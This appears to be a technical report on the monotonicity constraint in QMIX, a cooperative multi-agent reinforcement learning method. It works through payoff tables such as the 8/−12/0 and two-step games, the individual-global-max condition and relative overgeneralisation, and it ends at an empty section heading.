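# The monotonicity constraint in QMIX and the coordination failures it can cause

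## Teams that share one reward and act separately

QMIX is a method for training a team of artificial agents that all receive the same reward. It is used in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act well together. QMIX first appeared in 2018, and *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of it. During training, QMIX learns to estimate how well the whole team will do from the scores that each agent gives its own actions. The team estimate may never fall when a single agent's score rises.

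The monotonicity constraint lets each agent act alone after training. It also prevents QMIX from representing payoffs in which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment. On such payoffs, a team can settle for a joint action that is safe but clearly worse than the best one. Learners without the constraint can do the same because of relative overgeneralisation, a separate failure identified earlier, in which an agent prefers an action that does tolerably well with many partner actions over one that is best with the right partner action.

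### One reward for everybody

The standard formal model of a cooperative task with several agents is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, described in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026). At each step, all the agents act at the same time, each choosing an action using only what it has itself observed. The environment then moves to a new state, each agent receives its own observation, and the whole team receives a single number as its shared reward. The team aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step of delay.

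A *joint action* consists of one action from each agent. If two robots can each lift or wait, there are four joint actions. The reward depends on which of the four occurs, and neither robot controls that alone.

The simplest cooperative task has one state and one step, in which each agent acts once and the team receives a shared reward. A *payoff table* describes such a task completely by listing the reward for every joint action. With two agents, the rows are one agent's actions and the columns are the other's.

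Payoff tables also appear inside longer tasks. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that each state of a longer task has its own payoff table, in which the entry for a joint action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If a joint action gives no immediate reward but leads to a state worth 10, and γ is 0.9, its entry is 9. Unlike the entries in a one-step game, these change during training because the estimated values of later states change. A method that cannot handle a certain kind of table in a one-step game can therefore be expected to struggle wherever a longer task contains that kind of table, though how often longer tasks contain one is an empirical question.

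### Learning what an action is worth

QMIX and its relatives all grow out of *Q-learning*, a method for a single agent. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it will get by taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. This estimate is the *action value*. After each step the agent compares the old estimate with a fresh one and moves part of the way towards it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

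Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state, and α (alpha) is the learning rate. The quantity r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the *target*. Suppose the current estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 5, and γ is 0.9. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves from 2 to 2.35.

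The target includes one of the learner's own estimates, so an error in the value of a later state spreads back to earlier ones. It also includes a maximum over actions, which the learner must be able to find with little computation because every update needs it. In a one-step task, such as a payoff table, the target is just the reward. Researchers like payoff tables largely because errors in estimating future value can't cause the failures they see there.

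An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate acts *greedily*. Such an agent learns poorly because it never finds out when it has underrated an action it doesn't try. The usual fix is *epsilon-greedy exploration*, in which the agent takes its greedy action with probability 1 − ε and a randomly drawn action with probability ε. Training commonly starts with ε near 1, where the agent acts almost completely at random, and lowers it over time. In a team, each agent usually makes these random choices separately, as in the version of QMIX that Rashid and colleagues ran. With ten agents and ε = 0.1, all ten act greedily in only about 35 per cent of steps (0.9 to the tenth power). In the other 65 per cent, at least one agent acts at random while its teammates learn from the outcome.

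For tasks with too many states to list, a neural network replaces the table of estimates. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference between estimate and target. A replay buffer and an older copy of the network make training more stable. The *replay buffer* stores past steps, and the learner samples from it at random so that it does not train only on its latest experience. The older copy, refreshed now and then, supplies the next-state values in the target, so the target does not move at every update. The buffer's contents matter a good deal for QMIX, because a network that cannot match every target fits the most common cases in the buffer more closely. Those cases depend on how the agents behaved when they collected the data.

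### Why not one learner for the whole team?

The obvious way to handle a team is to treat it as one agent whose action is the joint action. Q-learning then applies unchanged, with a *joint value* for every joint action. No coordination problem remains, because the learner picks the best joint action and assigns each agent its part.

The first problem is the number of joint actions, which is kⁿ for n agents with k actions each. One resource-sharing task in *QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) has ten agents with ten actions each, and so ten billion joint actions. Every learning target contains a maximum over joint actions, and finding it by enumeration means checking all ten billion. Maximising separately for each agent would take a hundred look-ups. Amato notes more generally that the number of look-ups grows with the product of the agents' action counts under enumeration, but only with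 their sum when choosing one agent's action at a time.

A central learner also has subtler problems, including one that *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) calls the lazy agent. For example, one player in a two-player football team rewarded for goals may become the better scorer. The weaker player's shots then lead to worse results on average, so it learns to stop shooting and never improves.

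The other obstacle is limited information. A central controller needs every agent's observations when it chooses, but in many tasks the agents cannot share them in time because the channel between them is too slow or does not exist. Each agent must then choose from its own history of observations and actions. If all agents could see the full state, each could compute the same best joint action and play its own part. Under partial observation this method can fail, since two agents with different histories may compute different plans. The problem also becomes much harder to solve exactly. In the worst case, the computation needed for a fixed number of steps is roughly doubly exponential.

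Agents that must act separately can often be trained together. For example, robots that cannot communicate in the field can learn in a simulator, where the learning algorithm has access to everything. This arrangement is called *centralised training with decentralised execution*. Rashid and colleagues define it as letting the learning algorithm use every agent's history and the true state of the environment, while each agent's final policy may depend only on its own history. Amato remarks that nobody seems to have defined the term formally, and applies it to any method that uses information or coordination during learning that the agents will lack later. The narrower definition by Rashid and colleagues is enough for QMIX.

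### Two simple designs

The simplest way to get separate policies is to train separately. In *independent Q-learning* each agent i runs Q-learning on its own actions and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Write hᵢ for the agent's history and aᵢ for its action. The update is then the single-agent one with a subscript:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + α [ r + γ max Qᵢ(hᵢ′, aᵢ′) − Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ]

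The reward r still depends on every agent's action, but Qᵢ does not take the teammates' actions as input. The agent therefore learns an average over what its teammates did during training. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 when the partner helps and 0 when it does not. An independent learner will value that action at about 9 if the partner helps nine times in ten, but at about 2 if the partner helps two times in ten, even though the task is the same. Since the partner is learning too, the average keeps changing, and the convergence guarantee for single-agent Q-learning no longer applies. Independent Q-learning often does well in practice anyway, and Rashid and colleagues call it a surprisingly strong baseline.

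*Value decomposition networks*, or VDN, the method that Sunehag and colleagues introduced, train the agents together and still let them act apart. VDN gives each agent a score for each of its own actions and assumes that the joint value, usually written Q_tot, is the sum of the scores of the chosen actions:

Q_tot(h, a) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Without subscripts, h and a stand for the histories and actions of all agents. Training adjusts the sum to match the team's target, and no agent receives its own target. Suppose a one-step task gives a reward of 8, and the chosen actions of two agents currently score 3 and 1. Two independent learners would each move their own score towards 8. VDN moves the total, now 4, towards 8, and if the scores are stored in a simple table, it raises both by the same amount.

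The per-agent scores deserve a separate name. Both Amato and Rashid and colleagues point out that they are, strictly speaking, *utilities* and not values, because no single one of them estimates an expected return. One can add 100 to all of one agent's scores and subtract 100 from all of another's without changing any joint value. What counts for an agent's behaviour is only how its own actions compare with each other. (Many papers, including those on QMIX, loosely call the utilities value functions all the same.)

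The sum makes separate action safe with respect to the learned joint value. Say agent 1 scores its two actions 3 and 1, and agent 2 scores its two actions 2 and 5. The four sums are 5, 8, 3 and 6. The largest, 8, is 3 + 5, exactly what the agents get when each takes its own favourite without consulting the other. This holds for any number of agents, since a sum is largest when every term is. It also disposes of the ten billion joint actions, because the maximum in the learning target becomes a sum of separate maxima:

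y = r + γ [ max Q₁(h₁′, a₁′) + … + max Qₙ(hₙ′, aₙ′) ]

VDN assumes that the joint value is a sum of the agents' utilities, so switching agent 1 from one action to another changes the total by the same amount whatever agent 2 does. In the example, the change is always 2. Real payoffs may not have this property. When they don't, VDN learns the closest sum it can, and the greedy actions under that sum may not be the best ones in the task. QMIX keeps the utilities but replaces the sum with a more flexible combination, in which raising one agent's utility can never lower the joint value.

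### A lone A costs twelve

One small table has become the standard test of these methods. Son and colleagues introduced it in 2019 in the paper on QTRAN, a rival to VDN and QMIX. Two agents each choose among actions A, B and C, once, and share the payoff:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

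The best joint action is for both agents to choose A, which gives the team a reward of 8. If only one agent chooses A, the reward is −12, and if neither does, it is 0. For example, A could be lifting a heavy crate that two robots can move together but one would drop, while B and C are two ways of leaving it on the floor. This report calls it the 8/−12/0 game.

A learner that stores all nine entries can solve the game easily by picking the joint action with the reward of 8. The game is harder when each agent has only three utilities, one per action, and must choose by them without knowing the other's choice. For agent 1, A is 20 points better than B if agent 2 picks A (8 against −12), but 12 points worse if agent 2 picks B or C. No single ranking of agent 1's actions is right in both cases, and because the table is symmetric, agent 2 has the same problem.

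The payoffs also make the best outcome hard to reach from a bad starting point. Suppose both agents have settled on B. If one of them switches to C, the team's reward stays at 0, and if one switches to A, it drops to −12. The team gets 8 only if both switch to A at the same time, so an agent that tries A by itself collects evidence against the action it should be taking. Settling on A together is just as stable, because a single agent that switches away lowers the reward by 20. No series of single-agent improvements leads from both agents choosing B to both choosing A.

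Garrido-Merchán treats this table as the canonical example of a payoff that QMIX cannot represent, and newer papers still build their tests on it. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) includes a version with the prize raised to 12 and the penalty left at −12. Others enlarge the table, as *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does by generating random tables for larger teams. Each of its tables has as many positive entries as a single agent has actions, and one agent's deviation from a rewarded joint action brings a large loss. This means that 5 of the 125 joint actions have a positive reward with three agents and five actions each, and 8 of 32,768 with five agents and eight actions each.

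## What the monotonicity constraint requires and which payoff tables meet it

Adding up utilities, as VDN does, assumes more than separate action needs. The agents can act alone as long as the joint action with the highest joint value is also the one they reach when each picks its own favourite. Son and colleagues named this condition *individual-global-max*, or IGM. A joint value Q(h, a) satisfies it if there are utilities Q₁ to Qₙ for which

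argmax Q(h, a) = ( argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ) )

Here argmax is the action that gives the highest value. The argmax on the left is over all joint actions, and each argmax on the right is over a single agent's actions. Each utility takes only its own agent's history as input, and the equation must hold with the same utilities for every combination of histories.

IGM concerns only the highest entry of a payoff table. In a one-step game with a single best joint action, giving each agent a utility of 1 for its part in that joint action and 0 for its other actions always satisfies IGM. In the 8/−12/0 game, A gets 1 and B and C get 0, so both agents choose A. More generally, according to *MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), every task satisfies IGM if all agents see the full state and their networks have enough capacity.

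Under partial observation, some tasks have no individual utilities that lead agents to the best joint action when each maximizes its own. Suppose a team earns a reward only if both agents name the side on which a coin has landed, and only agent 2 sees the coin. The best joint action is for both to say what agent 2 saw. Agent 1 has the same history whether the coin shows heads or tails, so its utilities would have to rank both "heads" and "tails" highest. No method in which agents choose separately can solve this task, whatever it assumes about the joint value.

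### Why the constraint gives IGM

QMIX does not impose IGM directly. It imposes a condition on how the joint value depends on the utilities:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

The monotonicity constraint requires that raising one agent's utility while the others stay fixed never lowers the joint value. This must hold for all possible utility values, including those that no agent currently has.

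Rashid and colleagues prove that the constraint gives IGM by changing one agent's action at a time:

1. Take any joint action at all, with fixed histories.
2. Switch agent 1 to the action with its highest utility. Its utility rises or stays the same and the other utilities do not move, so by the constraint the joint value does not fall.
3. Do the same for agent 2, then agent 3, and so on to agent n. The joint value does not fall at any switch.
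4. Every agent now plays its own favourite, and the joint value is at least as high as at the start. Since the starting point was arbitrary, no joint action can have a higher joint value than this one.

In the previous section, agent 1's two actions had utilities of 3 and 1, and agent 2's had utilities of 2 and 5. If the joint value is the smaller of the two chosen utilities instead of their sum, the payoff table has 2 and 3 in the first row and 1 and 1 in the second. The minimum is also a monotonic function. From the bottom-left entry, min(1, 2) = 1, switching agent 1's action gives min(3, 2) = 2, and then switching agent 2's gives min(3, 5) = 3, the largest entry.

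When joint actions tie for the highest joint value, the two sides of the IGM equation can differ even if the mixing function meets the constraint. For example, a mixing function that always returns 0 meets the constraint because its derivatives are all zero. Every joint action then has the highest joint value, but each agent may still have a single favourite action. The proof shows that any combination of the agents' favourite actions is among the best joint actions. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* therefore writes IGM as an inclusion rather than an equality. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026), which uses monotonic mixing for teams of language-model agents, adds the proviso "with consistent tie-breaking".

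Monotonicity is sufficient for IGM but not necessary. The 8/−12/0 game satisfies IGM, as shown above, but no monotonic function of the agents' utilities reproduces its payoffs. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the method, already noted that monotonicity was not necessary, and Son and colleagues called it somewhat excessively restrictive. *ConcaveQ* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless incorrectly states that IGM requires the factorisation to be strictly monotonic. Some designs can represent every joint value function that satisfies IGM, but they are harder to train.

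### What the constraint buys

The constraint keeps the cheap maximum that VDN's sum made possible. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the short derivation. Write f for the mixing function. Because f never falls when a utility rises,

max f(Q₁, …, Qₙ) = f(max Q₁, …, max Qₙ)

so the learner finds each agent's highest utility and passes those n numbers through f once. As with VDN, that takes n·k look-ups for n agents with k actions each, instead of kⁿ.

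The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small StarCraft II battles that Rashid and colleagues built to test such methods. In the battle with the most learning agents, 27 marines fight 30. Each marine can move in four directions, attack any of the 30 enemies, stop, or (once dead) do nothing, which makes 36 actions. There are about 10⁴² joint actions, and QMIX finds the one with the highest estimated value in 972 look-ups.

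After training, the team no longer needs the mixing function. Each agent picks the available action with the highest value under its own utility function.

### Inside the network

QMIX has three parts. Each agent has an *agent network*, which takes the agent's current observation and last action, keeps a memory of earlier steps, and outputs a utility for each action. The agents can share one set of weights, in which case each also receives an identifying number so that they can still behave differently.

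The *mixing network* takes the utilities of the actions that the agents actually chose and turns them into the joint value. It is small, with one hidden layer:

Q_tot = w₂ · ELU( W₁ q + b₁ ) + b₂

Here q is the list of chosen utilities, W₁ and w₂ are weights, b₁ and b₂ are biases, and ELU is an increasing function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and maps a negative number x to eˣ − 1. The weights cannot be negative, but the biases can have any sign because they only shift the sums they are added to. Raising a utility therefore never lowers a hidden unit's output, so it never lowers the joint value either.

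The third part is a set of *hypernetworks*, networks that produce the weights of another network. They take the true state of the environment, which is available only in training, as input and output W₁, w₂, b₁ and b₂. Taking absolute values keeps the weights non-negative. Feeding the state directly into the mixing network would be simpler, but the non-negative weights would then force the joint value to rise with every state feature, even though an increase in a feature such as the distance between two units may help at one moment and hurt at the next. Hypernetworks let the joint value depend on the state in any way. The state can also change how much each agent's utility counts, but it can't make the joint value fall when a utility rises.

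The learner trains all three parts together on the same loss as VDN, the squared difference between Q_tot and the team's target. Because of the constraint, when a joint action turns out worse than predicted, the update lowers the utility of each chosen action or leaves it unchanged. When the joint action turns out better, the update raises each of these utilities or leaves it unchanged. A single outcome can lower one agent's utility and raise another's only through weights that the agents share.

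A mixing network of this kind with a single hidden layer cannot approximate every monotonic function arbitrarily closely, whichever non-decreasing activation function it uses (QMIX uses ELU). Both QMIX papers state that networks of this kind can, given enough hidden units. Every such single-layer network f satisfies f(0, 2) + f(2, 0) ≥ f(1, 1) + f(0, 0), because in each hidden unit one of the inputs (0, 2) and (2, 0) gives a weighted sum at least as large as (1, 1) does, and the other gives one at least as large as (0, 0) does. The minimum of two utilities is monotonic but violates this inequality, since the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. ELU narrows the class further because it is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases as its input grows. *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness* (2019) points out that a monotonic network with ELU or a similar activation can produce only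 convex functions. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) treats it as proven that networks with non-negative weights and convex activations cannot approximate every monotonic function, and shows how to fix this, for example by alternating an activation with its mirror image over at least four layers.

In QMIX's single hidden layer, if agent 2 has already switched to its better action, the input to every hidden unit is at least as high as before, and so is the slope of ELU there. Agent 1's switch to its own better action therefore adds at least as much as it would have added alone. Suppose a job needs only one helper, so the payoff is 0 if neither agent helps and 1 if one or both do. The payoff table is (0, 1; 1, 1), where semicolons separate the rows and each row is one of agent 1's actions. It is monotonic because helping never lowers the payoff. But the network cannot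 represent it, because the second helper adds nothing after the first adds 1. The closest table it can represent is (0.25, 0.75; 0.75, 1.25), which has its maximum at a best joint action but overestimates that action's payoff by 0.25.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice, but the available evidence suggests not much. Rashid and colleagues replaced ELU with a bounded activation, tanh, on the StarCraft battles and saw at most small gains in learning speed. The mixing functions learned with ELU on these battles were close to a weighted sum at nearly every step. On the three battles they examined, a version with both layers but no activation did almost as well as full QMIX. A version with a single linear layer can represent the same functions as that two-layer version, but it fell behind on the two harder battles. They concluded that most of the gain over VDN on these battles came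 from using the state and from having a second layer that made the fitting easier, and little from the ability to represent non-additive payoffs.

From here on, QMIX "can represent" anything that some monotonic function of the utilities can reproduce. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) analyse the method in the same idealised form in *Weighted QMIX* and acknowledge that real networks reach only part of this class.

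### One ranking per agent

Mahajan and colleagues give a test that needs only the payoff table, not a search through all possible mixing functions for one that fits. For each choice of actions by the teammates, the test ranks one agent's actions from best to worst. If two of these rankings conflict however ties are broken, the table is *nonmonotonic*. In practice it is enough to look for a flip, where one action is strictly better than another against one choice by the teammates and strictly worse against a different choice.

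The test works because utilities put an agent's actions in one fixed order. If the order of two actions by payoff flips depending on what the other agents do, then whichever action has the higher utility, the joint value would sometimes have to fall as the utility rises. Conversely, if no agent's order ever flips, each action's utility can be set to its rank. The payoffs then never fall as any utility rises, so a monotonic function can fit all of them exactly.

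For two actions, the test depends on the sign of a difference. The table below shows how much the team's payoff changes when agent 1 switches from A to B.

| Payoffs (agent 1's row A; row B) | Gain if agent 2 plays A | Gain if agent 2 plays B | VDN can represent it | QMIX can represent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 8; 3, 6 | −2 | −2 | yes | yes |
| 0, 1; 1, 8 | +1 | +7 | no | yes |
| 2, 1; 1, 8 | −1 | +7 | no | no |
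| 1, 0; 0, 1 | −1 | +1 | no | no |
| 8/−12/0 game | −20 | +12 | no | no |

VDN requires the two gains to be equal, but QMIX only requires that they not have opposite signs. The first row is the sum of utilities from the previous section. The other tables are symmetric, so agent 2's gains are the same as agent 1's.

The second table, from Rashid and colleagues, is the standard example of what QMIX adds. Two agents who both choose B get 8, one alone gets 1, and neither gets 0. A sum of the agents' utilities can't represent this table, because the two diagonal entries would have to add up to the same number as the other two, and 0 + 8 is not 1 + 1. The closest sum is (−1.5, 2.5; 2.5, 6.5), which is off by 1.5 in every entry. QMIX can fit the table almost exactly with one hidden unit in its mixing network. Let both agents have utility −3.5 for A and 3.5 for B, set both input weights and the output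 weight to 1, and let the final bias be 1. The joint value is then ELU(Q₁ + Q₂) + 1. This gives 7 + 1 = 8 when both agents choose B, 0 + 1 = 1 when one does, and e⁻⁷, or about 0.001, when neither does.

Raising the first entry from 0 to 2 gives the third table. Agent 1 should now play A against A and B against B, so no single ordering of its actions is right for both of agent 2's actions. The closest monotonic table, in squared error over the four entries, has 8 in the last cell and 4/3 in the other three. The 4/3 is the average of 2, 1 and 1, the entries whose order breaks the constraint. Both agents still choose B and get 8, and the estimate for that joint action is exact. So a team can still get the best payoff from a table that QMIX cannot represent.

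The fourth table is a pure matching game. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid et al.) lists two monotonic tables that fit it equally well. One has 1 where both agents choose A and 1/3 elsewhere, and the other has 1 where both choose B and 1/3 elsewhere. Either one leads the agents to a best joint action. Two more monotonic tables, which the paper does not list, have the same squared error of 2/3. One of them has 0 where agent 1 chooses B and agent 2 chooses A, and 2/3 in the other three cells. Under that fit, agent 1 prefers A and agent 2 prefers B, so the team gets 0.

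In the 8/−12/0 game the whole violation comes from A, since B and C are always tied with each other.

Several papers explain that QMIX cannot represent tasks in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment. The constraint also excludes tables in which the best action is fixed but the ranking of the other actions changes. Suppose agent 1 has three actions and agent 2 has two, with payoffs of (10, 10) for agent 1's action A, (5, 1) for B and (1, 5) for C. The ranking of B and C depends on agent 2's action, so the table is nonmonotonic. This violation also does no damage, because A is always agent 1's best action. A change in ranking matters for the team's behaviour only if it involves the best joint action, and even then it may have no effect, as (2, 1; 1, 8) shows.

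### When agents cannot see the state

The test so far assumes that every agent knows which table it is playing. When they don't, a task can fail even though each of its tables passes. Suppose there are two equally likely states. In one, the payoffs are (0, 1; 1, 8), so both agents should play B. In the other, they are (8, 1; 1, 0), so both should play A. Each table is monotonic by itself, and agents who could see the state would have no difficulty.

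If neither agent can observe the state, each has the same history, and so the same utilities, in both states. The mixing network takes the state as input, but it can only change how strongly each utility affects the joint value, not the sign of that effect. If the utilities rank B above A, they suit the first state, and the best the mixing network can do in the second is to output the table's average, 2.5, in every cell.

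Neither table poses a coordination problem on its own, but the agents face one because they can't tell the states apart. The payoffs that count for them are therefore the averages, (4, 1; 1, 4), which form a nonmonotonic matching game.

*On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines the effect of giving QMIX's mixing network state information that the agents lack. The constraint holds separately in every state, so the agents' greedy actions still maximise the mixed value in each one. The paper proves that using the state introduces no bias beyond what a version without it already has. It also cautions that the joint action with the highest value computed from both the state and the histories is best for agents that observe the full state, but may not be best for agents that don't.

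Li and colleagues prove a theorem about the same difficulty. They assume that each agent sees only its own part of the state and that the best joint action for each joint state is chosen uniformly at random. With enough agents, the expected share of joint states in which a monotonic factorisation picks the best joint action is then at most (e + 1)/k · δⁿ⁻¹, where k is the number of actions and δ is some number below 1. They read this as showing that monotonic mixing recovers only an arbitrarily small fraction of the best choices. But the argument relies on agents being unable to change their actions in response to things only their teammates see, which is true of every method in which agents act on their own histories. The bound therefore reflects the loss from acting on local information when that information is no guide to the right action, and a better mixing function would not reduce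 that loss.

### The two-step game and the random tables

Rashid and colleagues compared VDN and QMIX in 2018 on a two-step game. In the first step, only agent 1's choice matters. If it picks A, the agents move to a state where every joint action gives a reward of 7. If it picks B, they move to a state with the payoff table (0, 1; 1, 8). The best plan is for agent 1 to pick B in the first step and for both agents to pick B in the second, for a reward of 8.

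Both methods trained for 5,000 episodes with ε fixed at 1, so the agents acted at random and tried every joint action about equally often. Both agents saw the full state. This ruled out exploration and partial observation as explanations for the results, leaving only what each method could represent. The discount factor was 0.99, so the true values in the first step are 0.99 × 7 = 6.93 for A and 0.99 × 8 = 7.92 for B.

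| | First step: A | First step: B | Risky state: both A | One A, one B | Both B | Reward obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 6.93 | 7.92 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| VDN | 6.94 | 6.35 | −1.87 | 2.31 and 2.33 | 6.51 | 7 |
| QMIX | 6.93 | 7.92 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 8 |

VDN's learned values were close to the best fit that a sum of per-agent values can give, (−1.5, 2.5; 2.5, 6.5). This put its estimate for the best joint action about 1.5 too low, below the certain 7, so agent 1 chose the safe state. QMIX learned all the values correctly. Independent learners also got 7, because they valued action B in the risky state at 4.5, its average payoff (1 + 8)/2 when the partner acts at random.

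Variants of the two methods show that non-linear mixing was responsible for QMIX's score of 8 on this game. QMIX still got 8 without the state in its mixing weights, but it got 7 with a linear mixing network, as did VDN with an added term that depended on the state. The same group later found the opposite on the StarCraft battles.

The game remains a standard demonstration. Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026), in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, reran it with a fixed data set in which all joint actions were equally common. Over five random seeds, VDN again chose the safe state, while a monotonic mixing network reached the payoff of 8. They describe the risky state's payoffs as non-monotonic, but in the original game those payoffs pass the single-ranking test, which is why a monotonic network can learn them. VDN fails because the payoffs cannot be written as a sum of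 one term per agent.

The 2020 paper added a test on random payoff tables for two, three and four agents with two, three and four actions each. One entry in each table was 10, and the rest were drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and 10. The agents again acted entirely at random, and Rashid and colleagues recorded the highest joint value each method learned, taking the median of ten runs. QMIX's value was much closer to 10 than VDN's.

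Few of these tables can have been monotonic. A third of random tables with two agents and two actions pass the single-ranking test, but only one in 240 does with two agents and three actions. The experiment therefore mostly measured how well QMIX approximates tables it cannot represent, and QMIX did this clearly better than VDN. It did not measure whether the agents' greedy joint action was the right one. Rashid and colleagues had reason to look at the highest learned value, because it enters the targets in a longer task, but a method can learn a highest value near 10 for the wrong joint action.

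### Values that QMIX cannot represent and policies that it can

QMIX cannot represent the payoffs of the 8/−12/0 game, but this does not imply that it cannot play the game well. It can still represent the policy in which both agents choose A. The utilities of 1, 0 and 0 from the start of this section produce that policy, even with the plain sum that VDN uses.

In any one-step game, QMIX can represent a policy that plays any given joint action, good or bad. If each agent has a utility of 1 for its part of the joint action and 0 for its other actions, the agents will play it. *Weighted QMIX* uses a table of this kind in one of its proofs, with the same value c in every cell except one, which has a slightly higher value. The table is monotonic wherever the higher cell lies. In a longer task where every agent sees the state, the same construction works in each state, so QMIX can represent every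 deterministic joint policy. Under partial observation, it can represent every deterministic policy in which each agent's action depends only on its own history, and agents acting separately couldn't carry out any other deterministic policy. It can't represent an agreement to play A together half the time and B together the other half, but a team with a shared reward doesn't need one, because some deterministic policy always does at least as well.

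Mahajan and colleagues note that QMIX may still learn the best policy when it cannot represent the best value function. For the payoff table (2, 1; 1, 8), for example, the policy it learns is the best one. When QMIX settles on a bad joint action in a one-step game, utilities that select the good one were also available, so the cause must be how training chose among the available utilities. That choice depends on which payoff errors the fit allows, and therefore on how often each joint action appears in the data.

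A wrong value estimate for one state can cause a wrong choice in an earlier state, even when the agents would act correctly in the state itself. In the two-step game, VDN's agents would have chosen correctly in the risky state, since its estimate was highest for both agents choosing B. They never got the 8 because, one step earlier, agent 1 compared that estimate of 6.51 with 7 and chose the 7. In a longer task, each state's highest joint value feeds into the targets for the states before it, so a team can choose wrongly at a step with monotonic payoffs because of a wrong estimate for a later step with non-monotonic payoffs.

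## Relative overgeneralisation: how learners come to prefer the safe action

Independent learners have no monotonicity constraint, yet they also often end up with a payoff of 0 in the 8/−12/0 game. The explanation predates QMIX and requires only a payoff table and an average.

### The penalty game and the climbing game

In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) asked whether ordinary Q-learning leads two agents to the best joint action when they play the same one-step game many times. They compared independent learners with *joint-action learners*, which also see the partner's actions. A joint-action learner keeps a value for every joint action and counts how often the partner has played each action.

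Two of their payoff tables became standard tests. Agent 1 chooses the row, agent 2 chooses the column, and p is the size of a penalty.

| Penalty game | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 10 | 0 | −p |
| **Agent 1: B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | −p | 0 | 10 |

| Climbing game | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
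| **Agent 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In the penalty game the team gets 10 if both agents choose A or both choose C, and loses p if one chooses A and the other C. Both choosing B gives only 2, and every other pair of actions gives 0, so B never leads to a loss. Early in training, while the partner is choosing at random, A and C each average (10 − p)/3 and B averages 2/3, so B looks best whenever p is above 8. With p = 100, A and C average −30. Both agents move to B, and B is the best reply to a partner who plays B. Claus and Boutilier varied the penalty, ran 100 trials at each setting, and found that its size strongly affected how often the agents reached a joint action worth 10.

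In the climbing game, agent 1's actions A, B and C average −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67 against a random partner, and agent 2's average −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so both agents start by preferring C. Agent 1 can then raise the reward from 5 to 6 by moving to B, and agent 2 can raise it to 7 by following. They stop there because reaching 11 requires both agents to switch to A at the same time, and if only one switches, the reward is −30. Claus and Boutilier observed their learners taking these steps. They also give a theorem that, if exploration dies out slowly enough, both kinds of learner end at a *Nash equilibrium*, though not necessarily the best one. A Nash equilibrium is a joint action that no agent can improve by switching alone.

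Joint-action learners did little better than independent ones. They could learn every entry in the table, including the 11, but they scored each of their own actions by averaging its entries, weighted by how often the partner had played each column. When the partner rarely plays A, this average for A is nearly as low as an independent learner's estimate.

### Where the name comes from

The term "relative overgeneralisation" comes from *cooperative coevolution*, a form of evolutionary computation in which separate populations of candidate solutions evolve side by side, each solving one part of a problem. A candidate's score depends on the partners it is paired with from the other populations. A population corresponds to an agent, a candidate to an action, and a candidate's share of its population to the probability that the agent plays that action.

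Wiegand (2003), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, defined relative overgeneralisation as the behaviour that occurs when populations drift towards "areas of the space in which there are many strategies that perform well" with the partners they interact with. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, applied the term to learning agents that prefer a worse equilibrium to the best one because each agent's action in the worse equilibrium is "a better choice when matched with arbitrary actions from the collaborating agents".

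Wiegand argued that these algorithms can settle on a poor solution even with infinite populations, perfect information and no random noise. In one experiment, he scored candidates by their best, average or worst result with two to five partners, with 50 runs each. Scoring by the best result did significantly better than the other two on the harder of two test problems, which suggested a remedy. Panait, Luke and Wiegand (2006), in *Biasing Coevolutionary Search for Optimal Multiagent Behaviors*, developed the idea of biasing the search towards the best collaborations. The right amount of bias is hard to fix in advance. Panait, Wiegand and Luke, in *A Sensitivity Analysis of a Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithm Biased for Optimization*, found that a constant bias was quite sensitive to the properties of the problem.

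### The threshold of 0.375

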